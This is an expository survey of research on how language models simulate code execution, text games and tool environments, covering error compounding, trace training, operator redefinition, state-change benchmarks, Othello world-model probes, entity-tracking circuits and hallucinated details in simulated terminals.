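A model that always picks the most probable token and reads a limited amount of text is formally a finite automaton, as Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. It can read only a finite number of different texts, and it always gives the same reply to each. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its memory is limited. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B an unlimited external memory and used it to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that is suitably encoded on its tape.

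The machine has 15 states and two symbols. At each step, a small program around the model fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The program stores these, and the cycle repeats. The program is limited to simple text matching and counting so that it can't be the source of the universality.

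Only 29 different prompts can occur, so Schuurmans proved the result by running all 29 and checking the replies. Not every model he tried succeeded. He could not get Flan-U-PaLM to handle "if … then … else" reliably, so he rewrote each rule to use only "if … then".

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the external memory and changed the loop that runs the model so that the text itself serves as the memory. The model reads a short window at the front of a long string, its output is added to the far end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The string then works like a queue, and everything in it eventually reaches the front. Some outputs are two symbols long, which lets the string grow. Otherwise, the system could use only as much memory as its input took up.

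The researchers translated the same Turing machine into 2,027 rules for this kind of system and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google chat model, applied every rule correctly. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the only computing outside the model was moving the window. But chat services don't move text this way, and the proof again requires unlimited length and a loop that always takes the most probable token.

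In both constructions, the model looks up one entry in a finite table at each step, and somebody has checked every entry in advance. The proofs work because accuracy per step is exactly 100%. In ordinary use it is lower, and when a user asks a chat model to run a page of Python, the steps are too varied to check one by one. The result is therefore little evidence of how often the chat model will be right.

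### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a trace right with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps. The probability of n correct steps in a row is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a trace of 100 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. Solving for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps at p = 0.99 and after 693 steps at p = 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the optimistic conclusion that an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which looks small on a test of single steps, lets the model run programs ten times as long.

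The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. A model can do better than pⁿ by checking its work or by finding a shortcut, as ChatGPT did with the primes. Programs also differ in how much an error matters. In the altered loop above, writing 1 instead of 0 in the first line changes the final answer from −86 to 34, even if the model works out every later line correctly. In another program, a later line might overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it. Some steps are also harder than others, so an average p can be misleading for a particular program.

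Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes on a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any working.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

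A longer transcript might be harder to use even if it contains no mistakes, or the model's earlier mistakes might cause new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. The more errors the researchers put in, the worse every model did, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token prediction itself, since a transcript full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total. A mistake in a simulated interpreter can therefore make its later steps less reliable, as well as pass on a wrong value.

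Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each turn. The experiment doesn't settle which matters more. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

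The last experiment measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. When answering directly, none of the models managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in every 9,750 steps. These were the leading models of 2025, and the task is easy because the model can add numbers in any order or in groups. Models might manage far fewer steps in a program whose steps depend more closely on each other.

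### Training on traces

In 2014, Zaremba and Sutskever trained recurrent networks to predict the output of short programs directly. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write down each line a Python function executes and the values of its variables along the way. They called this scratchpad tracing, and it worked better than predicting the output directly. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history and describes a later variant in which the model keeps updating a single scratchpad with the current values.

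Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *CWM* (Code World Model), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The team collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them and ran them with a tool that records the local variables before and after every line. It added traces from competition programs and from the test suites of real software projects. The model was trained on these traces after general pretraining and before it learned to answer as an assistant.

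Each training example starts with the source code. Then the text alternates between the values of the local variables and the next line to run. If a variable hasn't changed, the trace shows an ellipsis in place of its value, which keeps long traces short. In the factorial loop, for example, the step that moves i from 3 to 4 would show the new i and leave out x. The format ignores global variables and anything the program does outside its own memory, such as writing a file. A model can therefore learn from these traces how `x` changes, but not what happens on the disk. (CWM's training also included recorded sessions in which AI agents worked in real software environments, which do involve files.)

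The team tested CWM on CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with given inputs, where the task is to predict the return value. CWM scored 94.0% when it reasoned in ordinary language first, and 88% when it wrote a full trace in its own format. It scored 66.6% when asked for the output directly, and 58.1% when it had to jump to the return value within the trace format. On these short functions, writing out the steps in either form eliminated most of the errors CWM made when it answered directly.

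Reasoning in ordinary language had two advantages over traces, so its higher score doesn't show that it is a better way to follow a program. It used more tokens, 1,164 on average against 497 for a trace. The final stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded it, and its score rose by 11 points while the score for traces stayed about the same. Before that stage, full traces were ahead, at 87.3% against 83.3%.

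In the CruxEval test, 96.9% of the predicted variable states in the traces exactly matched the real ones. If errors were independent, a ten-state trace would be entirely correct 73% of the time, which is lower than the 88% of outputs that were right. Either shorter traces or errors concentrated in a few difficult functions would explain the difference.

Smaller models with 8 billion parameters allowed a cleaner test of the training data. Adding traces raised their accuracy at predicting outputs on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software bugs they could fix barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

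The Meta team also asked models whether a program would ever stop. Running a program can't show that it never stops, because one still running after an hour might stop in the next minute. On 230 programs, half of which run forever, CWM and Qwen3-32B were both right about 94% of the time with reasoning. Without reasoning, CWM scored 37%, below the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Answering correctly requires reasoning about the program as a whole, for example by noticing that a counter never reaches its limit. A model can also use this kind of reasoning to predict outputs without tracing every step, and some questions require it.

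### Jumping ahead and checking its own code

Tracing every line of a program is slow, and programmers rarely want a full trace. They use a debugger, a tool that runs a program to a chosen line and shows the variables there. Beck and colleagues trained language models to imitate debuggers. The user can ask to move to the next line, the end of the current function or some later line, and the model predicts the program's state there without writing the steps in between.

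The largest model was CWM with further training on debugger sessions. When it jumped straight to a function's return, it predicted 77.9% of CruxEval outputs correctly, compared with 58.1% for the original CWM on the same kind of test. Telling it which line contained the return statement raised this to 83.2%. Evidently, much of the original model's difficulty in predicting outputs without working through each step came from too little training of this kind, at least for short functions. Accuracy still fell as the model skipped more steps, and it fell faster for a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters. The models nearly always predicted the right line of code, and most of their mistakes were in the values of the variables.

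The models can also work backwards from a program's result to an input that would produce it. A real interpreter can't do this, since many inputs can lead to the same result. If a function returns the sum of two numbers and the sum is 10, the inputs could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. The model samples an input, and the researchers counted it as correct if running the function on it gave the right result. The largest model succeeded 66.5% of the time.

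A model that can predict a program's output might also be able to check code it has just written. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, using programming competition problems whose solutions are harder to follow than the programs in CruxEval. On one set of problems, the released version of CWM correctly predicted the output of model-written solutions 57.7% of the time. The researchers trained CWM's base version to explain real executions in ordinary language, then rewarded it for correct predictions. The resulting model reached 85.0% accuracy, or 80.2% when it was also trained to solve the problems.

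They then had the model write a solution, predict what it would print on the example tests, and either submit or revise it. The model solved 63.2% of the problems this way, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems and 65.3% for the same procedure with real execution in place of prediction. Predicting the output gave about half the improvement that running the code did. Models without this training did worse with this procedure than when they answered once, because they often predicted the output wrongly or ignored the prediction.

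Maimon and colleagues name heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms, as the main remaining weakness. A real computer does such arithmetic easily but, unlike a model, can't skip a pointless loop unless somebody has programmed it to. Prediction is most useful when running the code is slow or impossible, for example because part of it is missing. A separate problem is that a model may not make clear that it predicted an output without running anything.

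### Changing the rules of the language

All these tests use programming languages that are common in the training data. A model could do well on them either by learning how `+` behaves in general or by learning only that `+` means addition. The difference can matter in practice because many languages let programmers redefine operators.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models follow a programming language's stated rules or rely on the usual meanings of its symbols. They wrote programs in a small version of C, gave models a complete set of formal rules for running them, and asked for the final values of all variables. In one condition, `+` swapped meanings with `-`, `*` with `/`, and `<` with `>`. In another, rare letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, so the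 models had no usual meanings to rely on.

In a first test of whether they could read the rules, most of the 11 models matched formal rules to their plain English descriptions almost perfectly, so failures on the main task are unlikely to come from the notation alone. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of programs for which they gave the right final values.

| Model | Programs | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
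|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with written steps | written by people | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| o3-mini | written by people | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | written by people | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | written by people | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | randomly generated | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | randomly generated | 69 | 26 | 49 |

Most models found a familiar symbol with a new meaning much harder than letters they had rarely seen. The usual meaning of `+` evidently interferes with the one in the prompt, because if the new rules were the only difficulty, the rarely seen letters should have been at least as hard.

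Writing out the steps raised Llama's score from 29% to 75% when the operators had their usual meanings, but left it at 3 or 4% when the meanings were swapped. A trace makes each step easier, but the model still has to carry it out. If it treats `+` as addition even after the swap, the trace will consistently record the wrong calculation.

Reasoning models partly close the gap. On the short programs written by people, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only three points when the meanings were swapped, and GPT-5-mini lost 20. Other models' scores depended on details that shouldn't matter, such as the notation used for the rules. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 71% when the rules were in one standard notation and 7% when they were in another.

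The gap widened again on the randomly generated programs, where the swap lowered Gemini's score by 43 points. These programs are hard even under the usual meanings, with a median length of 794 lines and deeply nested conditions. The number of steps can't be the whole reason for the drop, because Gemini's score fell only nine points on a third set of programs that took nearly as many steps to run (a median of 180, against 190 for the random programs). A language model had translated this third set from competition solutions, and its programs were much shorter and had simpler structures. Perhaps a model can follow an unusual rule while the rest of the program is easy to follow, but slips back into the usual meaning when it isn't. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

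Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for complete traces of the short programs, with every rule and every intermediate state in the right order. Only four models got any completely right. Gemini did best, tracing 32% correctly under the usual meanings, in a notation where it had given the right final values for 99% of the same programs. One slip in naming a rule spoils a trace, so the low score doesn't prove that Gemini reached its answers in some other way, but it does mean that a correct final answer is poor evidence that a model followed the rules it was given. Gemini's score for complete traces didn't fall when the meanings were swapped. It was 35%, though the programs it could trace perfectly were probably the easiest ones.

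## Tracking what changes in a text adventure or tool environment

Most simulated worlds leave no written record of their state, unlike an execution trace, in which the model writes out the value of every variable as it goes. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure that Nick Walton released in 2019, players could type any action, and a language model wrote what happened next. The game first ran on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that Walton had trained further on text adventures. Its world consisted purely of the model's output, "with inconsistent results", according to *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024).

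State drift is the gradual loss or contradiction of facts established earlier. The typical errors concerned rooms, possessions and deaths. A player could leave a cellar by its north door, go back south and arrive in a forest. A sword dropped in one room could be back in the player's hand a few turns later, and a guard the player had killed might start a conversation.

An ordinary text adventure keeps a table of where each object is, how the rooms connect and who is still alive. The command `take sword` changes one entry, and the game builds its later descriptions from the table. AI Dungeon had no such table, so its model had only the transcript to work from, as a model simulating a terminal does. That model, GPT-2, could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so in a long game it often could no longer read a room's description by the time the player went back there.

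Later models read far more text, but they still have to work out the current state from it. Suppose a player takes a lamp and a rope, ties the rope to a railing and gives the lamp to a monk. To answer `inventory` correctly, the model has to find all four actions in the transcript and apply them in order. If the lamp burns oil, it may have gone out without anyone mentioning it.

### Changes the player makes and changes the world makes

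Wang and colleagues tested these two kinds of change separately, using 31 small text games about scientific and everyday ideas. The games are programs, so the correct next state is always known. GPT-4 received the complete current state as a structured list of objects and their properties, along with the player's action and, in most conditions, a description of the game's rules. It then had to predict the next state.

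In one game, the player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The action changes the sink from off to on, and the cup then fills with water without any further action. When an action changed something, GPT-4 predicted its direct effects correctly at most 77.1% of the time. For changes that happened without a further action, like the cup filling, its best score was 49.7%, and at most 24.4% without the rules. When it had to predict the whole step at once, it got at most 59.9% of the steps with changes right.

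GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were mainly in properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature, or knowledge of how things work, such as a camera's aperture. When it had to predict the changes caused by an action together with those that happen on their own, it also tended to leave out changes of the second kind that it got right when asked about them alone.

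If every step changed something and errors were independent, a model with 59.9% accuracy would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was not a reliable simulator. Their measurement was the first of its kind, but it tested a model from 2023.

Four of the researchers did the same task on about 100 transitions and got 80% right, against 49% for GPT-4. They had picked the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, then tried to choose ten of its successes and ten of its failures from each. GPT-4's score was therefore largely determined by how the sample was chosen, and the comparison doesn't measure the gap between people and the model. The researchers' own score does show that the rules usually determined an answer that a careful person could find.

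### Tools with their code supplied

The same problem arises in tool environments, which are programs that an AI agent operates through function calls, such as a booking system with a function for blocking dates. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could stand in for such programs. Each of its 400 samples, drawn from 167 environments, contains the complete state before a call, the call itself and the function's code. The model has to return the reply the agent would see and a list of changes to the stored data.

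A checker applies these changes to the old state and compares the result with what the real program produced. It scores the reply and the new state separately, and each has to match exactly.

When a call changed nothing, all seven models got the state right in 99 or 100% of cases. A program that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100% on these samples, so the other 300 are a better test of whether a model can track changes. The table shows the percentage of those 300 that each model got right. The first two columns are for models answering without written reasoning.

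| Model | Correct reply | Correct new state | Correct new state, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69 | 10 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73 | 23 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5 | 82 | 21 | 22 |

Most models got the reply right far more often than the state. One sample calls a function that checks a one-time password. The real program updates five fields in three records, including the number of attempts and the time of the check. Six of the seven models returned the correct reply, but none produced the correct state. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, left out the time and the field that records a successful verification.

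Such an error, like a silent deletion in a terminal, stays hidden from the agent until a later call depends on it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, between 60 and 100% of the wrong states came with a correct reply when the call made one to five changes. With six changes, the share ranged from 23% for Gemini to 72% for GPT-5.4.

A model could also get the state right but the reply wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often returned a bare message such as "Security not found" where the program would have returned a record containing the message and a success flag, so its reply was marked wrong. With reasoning turned on, its accuracy on replies to state-changing calls rose from 12% to 61%, while its accuracy on states rose by only two percentage points.

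Some errors contradicted information in the prompt. In one sample, the agent asked to mark a task as completed. The state listed the task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed. In another, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, and four models rejected them. Three of the models gave the false reason that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. Liu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how such systems usually work overrides the code, much as the usual meaning of `+` interfered when Thimmaiah and colleagues redefined it in their tests.

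Other errors were omissions. For calls that made three or more changes and should have added a new record, such as a log entry, the model had left out the addition in 68 to 79% of the cases where it got the state wrong. An action does not mention the log entry, just as the earlier one did not mention the water in the cup.

### Is there a cliff?

Liu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a "state-change cliff". They say it starts at three changes in one part of the paper and at five in another, and in their conclusion they describe a "pronounced but non-monotonic decline". The original benchmark is too small to show exactly where the drop starts. It has 25 samples with one change and 25 with two, but some of the higher counts have only four to six samples, so a single answer can move a score by up to 25 percentage points.

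An appendix repeats the test on an expanded set with 100 samples for every number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the range across the seven models without reasoning for both sets. The last column is calculated from the average success rate for one change, 68%, treating every further change as an independent chance to fail, as in the formula pⁿ for execution traces.

| Changes | Original set (%) | Expanded set (%) | Expanded set, average (%) | If errors were independent (%) |
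|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100 | 98–100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 36–72 | 53–81 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 8–28 | 22–39 | 35 | 46 |
| 3 | 24–36 | 0–30 | 23 | 31 |
| 4 | 6–30 | 11–19 | 16 | 21 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 1–6 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 0–8 | 3–9 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 6–50 | 6–24 | 19 | 6 |
| 8–12 | 3–21 | 0–6 | 4 | 2 |

In the original set, most models did better with three changes than with two. The average no longer shows this in the expanded set, so it was probably an accident of the small sample. Accuracy falls most between one change and two, before either of the proposed cliffs. Independent errors alone would produce a steep decline without a cliff. The measured averages roughly follow that curve, but drop well below it at five changes. Accuracy then recovers at seven changes in both sets, which a cliff wouldn't predict.

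The recovery happens because the number of changes is a poor measure of difficulty. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar counts as ten changes, but they all follow one template, and nearly every model got that sample right. Checking the one-time password makes only five changes, but each requires separate reasoning.

Exact matching also penalizes errors in values that cannot be determined from the prompt. In the password sample, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields and failed only because its time was 34 seconds off, though the prompt did not include the clock reading. The answer would have passed under the Qwen Team's standard for runtime metadata, which requires only a plausible value in the right format.

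For six of the models, clock readings and identifiers generated at run time appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on samples with three or more changes. Even if all of these failures were counted as successes, the models would get only about 30 to 42% of those samples right. Unpredictable values therefore can't explain most of the overall decline, though they may explain more of it at particular numbers of changes, such as five.

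The results with reasoning are harder to interpret, because only DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by more than three points. One would expect more models to benefit, since they had the code and the complete state, and writing out the steps eliminated most of CWM's errors on short Python functions. Five of the seven models also scored between 21 and 23% without reasoning, though each came from a different developer.

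One possible reason is that many of the samples depend on information that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as clock values or the benchmark's conventions for recording changes. A small, 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on other environments got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven. This fits the explanation, since the small model had presumably learned the conventions from its training examples. The low scores are good evidence that these models were unreliable substitutes for the real programs, but weaker evidence that they could not follow the code.

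Both benchmarks also make the task easier than AI Dungeon did, because they give the model the correct state before every step. They test whether a model can update a state, but not whether it can recover one from a long transcript. Researchers have studied that second ability by looking inside the networks.

### A board inside the network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, such as C5 and D6. A person would replay the game on a board to tell which moves are legal next.

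In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million records of random legal Othello games. They gave it no rules or board, and represented the squares as 60 arbitrary tokens. The trained network, Othello-GPT, predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing the games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with C5 from the training data.

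To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked just as well for boards that legal moves could not produce. The network evidently used its representation of the board to predict moves.

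Those probes were small neural networks themselves, and simpler linear ones had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer could then flip or remove a disc.

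The representation has gaps, however. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often determined the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The probes of Li and colleagues were less accurate on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for many moves, so something like state drift occurs even in a network that makes almost no mistakes.

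Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each possible state a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled examples, and looked at how the networks labelled new ones. In Othello, many different games lead to the same board. A network that had organized what it learned around boards would give all of these games the same label and tell apart games that led to different boards. The networks tended instead to group games by which moves were legal next, so they often treated different boards as the same.

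This is compatible with the finding by Shai and colleagues that transformers kept distinctions that did not yet affect the next symbol, because the two methods measure different things. A probe shows whether the network's activations contain a distinction, while Vafa and colleagues tested which distinctions the network relies on when it learns something new. Othello-GPT can contain a board state that a probe can read, and use it to find legal moves, without using it as the basis for learning other tasks.

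Yuan and Søgaard (2025) consider the evidence for a learned board stronger than before. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy when they matched these features without supervision. The board is therefore unlikely to have been a peculiarity of one small network, but this result doesn't answer Vafa and colleagues' objection about new tasks.

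### Combining rearrangements

A person replaying an Othello game updates the board after each move. A transformer can't do this for long in a single pass because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need one layer per move. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for the method that transformers use instead. They trained models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements, much like the cup problem in the previous section. Most experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open language models.

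The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements. Suppose the instructions are a, b, c and d. One layer combines the effects of a and b, and separately those of c and d. The next layer combines these two results. Each layer doubles the number of instructions covered, so seven layers are enough for 128. The model can find the order of the objects after d without first working out their order after b.

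Some models learned a variation that starts with a shortcut. Any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects. A model can work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even by counting, without following the objects, and this rules out half of the possible final orders. It then finds the right one among the rest by combining neighbours as before.

The evidence comes from probes and from copying activations between runs. With each additional layer, the probes could read the correct order for sequences about twice as long. In the models with the shortcut, the probes could read whether the total was odd or even several layers before they could read the order. None of the models showed any sign of step-by-step updating.

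The order of the training examples partly determined which method a model learned, so two models that perform equally well on short sequences may use different methods. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly, and those using the shortcut generally failed sooner. The shortcut's first stage kept working on longer sequences than its second, so these models could still tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even after they had lost track of the actual order.

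These models had trained specifically on rearrangements, and it was unclear whether language models use the same method for situations described in ordinary English.

### Boxes and their contents

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models apparently do not. It used Kim and Schuster's 2023 task, which resembles a small text adventure. The text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The main results are for CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

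The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last word. One set predicted which objects were in the queried box, and was right nearly 90% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. Another predicted where each object was, whichever box was queried, and was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model had computed the contents of the queried box but had no complete record of the others. If it applied the instructions one after another, the box's earlier contents would appear at earlier layers, but they did not. The model seems to gather everything relevant to the query at once, at the end of the text.

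Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar process in four chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In their task, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then the text swaps the contents. The models keep the original pairs rather than recording the sock under Box R. Each box shares an internal tag with the object first placed in it. When a model is asked about Box R, some attention heads use the swap to replace R's tag with S's, and other heads then fetch the object with that tag, the sock.

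To locate this process, Oh and Demberg copied activations from a run with a different arrangement. Copying them at the end of the swap sentence had a limited effect, mostly on one box, while copying them at the end of the question changed the answers for all the boxes much more strongly. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The details varied between models, and most of the tests involved only three boxes and a single swap.

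In both studies, a change remains an instruction in the text until a question makes it relevant. This can give correct answers, but only if the model applies each instruction to the right thing. Tang and colleagues found that the model often fails to do this for removals. When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, CodeLlama attaches a tag to the word "jar" that makes it less likely to name a jar later. The tag that affects the answer marks only the object, not the box it was removed from.

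The original task could not reveal this flaw, because it never used the same object twice. The researchers therefore wrote new examples in which removing an object everywhere would give the wrong answer:

| Situation | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that has none, then asks about the box with the hat | 84% | 49% |
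| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag from the activations brought back the missing object in 59 to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is strong evidence that the tag was the main cause. Erasing the tag helped less with the peach, where the model also has to account for which instruction came last.

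A terminal user can easily create the second situation by keeping a file called `report.txt` in each of two directories and deleting one of them. A model that worked like CodeLlama would tend to treat both as deleted. This is a different mistake from printing a deleted file, but in both cases the model fails to combine the deletion correctly with the rest of the transcript. Llama 3.1 70B made all three mistakes less often than CodeLlama. Both models are now old, and current ones may have a better method, though nobody has yet shown what it is.

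Tang and colleagues also found that the information linking a removal to a particular box became harder to read as the text grew longer, while the cruder tag on the object stayed readable. They suggest this is why written reasoning helps, since it divides a long series of changes into short stretches. A text adventure can do the same by printing the player's inventory after every turn. The model then only has to apply the latest action to the latest list, although a mistake in one list will carry over into the next. Developers can avoid that by keeping the list in an ordinary program outside the model.

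## Details the transcript never settled

A model can lose track of a file's contents only if the transcript has settled them, and the transcript settles very little about most of a simulated machine. Suppose a user lists a directory in a simulated terminal and the model prints three names: `notes.txt`, `photos` and `report.pdf`. No command has written anything to `notes.txt`, so the transcript contains only its name. The user then types `cat notes.txt`, and the model prints a to-do list.

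Now suppose the user goes back to just before that reply and draws it again a hundred times. With made-up but reasonable probabilities, the replies might divide like this:

| What the model prints | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| A to-do list | 40% |
| Notes from a meeting | 25% |
| One line, such as "This is a test file." | 20% |
| A shopping list | 10% |
| Nothing, as if the file were empty | 5% |

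The wording would also vary within each row. If a to-do list has four items, each with ten equally likely options, there are 10,000 possible lists, so two runs would rarely print the same one. Before the loop sampled a reply, the file consisted of a name and these probabilities.

If a real machine printed the file a hundred times, the contents would be the same each time. Someone who had never opened that file might assign the same probabilities to its contents as the model does, but those probabilities would reflect the person's ignorance of a fact, whereas the simulated file has no contents to know. The to-do list is therefore hallucinated state, meaning details of the simulated system that the model outputs as fact although neither the transcript nor a real system settled them.

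At temperature zero, the model would print the same list every time, which makes the file look more real than it is. Running `date` first might change the list because it adds text to the transcript, though on a real computer the command wouldn't affect the file.

Once the list is in the transcript, later replies have to be consistent with it. `grep milk notes.txt`, which prints the lines of the file that contain "milk", now has one correct output. Small details also constrain later replies. If the user had first asked for the number of words and the model had printed 37, the model would have had to give the file exactly 37 words when it later printed the contents.

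In principle, it doesn't matter whether the user asks first for a file's contents, c, or their word count, w. A perfect predictor that gives the count first draws w with probability p(w), then the contents with probability p(c | w). Since the contents determine the count, p(w) · p(c | w) = p(c), which is the probability of the same contents if the user had asked for them first. Making details up late therefore needn't cause inconsistency. A real model, however, may give a count of 37 because that is a typical length for a note, and then write 52 words.

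### Rendering as needed

janus, whose distinction between simulators and simulacra the first section introduced, described such simulations in 2022 as partially observed and "lazily-rendered". A couple of pages of text leave almost everything about the world behind them open, so the simulator has much less to carry forward than a complete model of that world. It can fill in details when somebody looks. In exchange, it needs a good sense of what would plausibly be there, which janus compares to human imagination. A video game also draws only the room the player is in, but its files already determine what is in the next room.

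Next-token training naturally leads a model to fill in details that the transcript never settled. When somebody in a training document opens a file for the first time, its contents come from a disk that the network never had access to. The network can at best spread probability over the plausible contents. The sampling loop then picks one version, as it does with the digits of an unknown identifier.

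### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the same point with a guessing game. One person picks an object, say a teapot, and answers up to twenty yes-or-no questions about it while another player tries to work out what it is. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it agrees but doesn't pick one. Each answer it gives is consistent with its earlier answers and narrows the set of possible objects.

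When the user gives up guessing, the chatbot might say the object was a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, such as a vase, that fits all the same answers. This couldn't happen if it had settled on the teapot at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues call the remaining objects a superposition. The term describes what the text leaves open, and they don't claim that the network contains a list of the objects. They also apply the term to characters. A chatbot doesn't start a conversation as one fully specified character, and each reply rules out some of the characters it could have been.

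People can play this way too. The physicist John Archibald Wheeler described a "surprise version" of the game in which nobody chooses an object in advance, and the questions and answers gradually create one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version played with a language model and compares it to Wheeler's.

### Asking models to keep a secret

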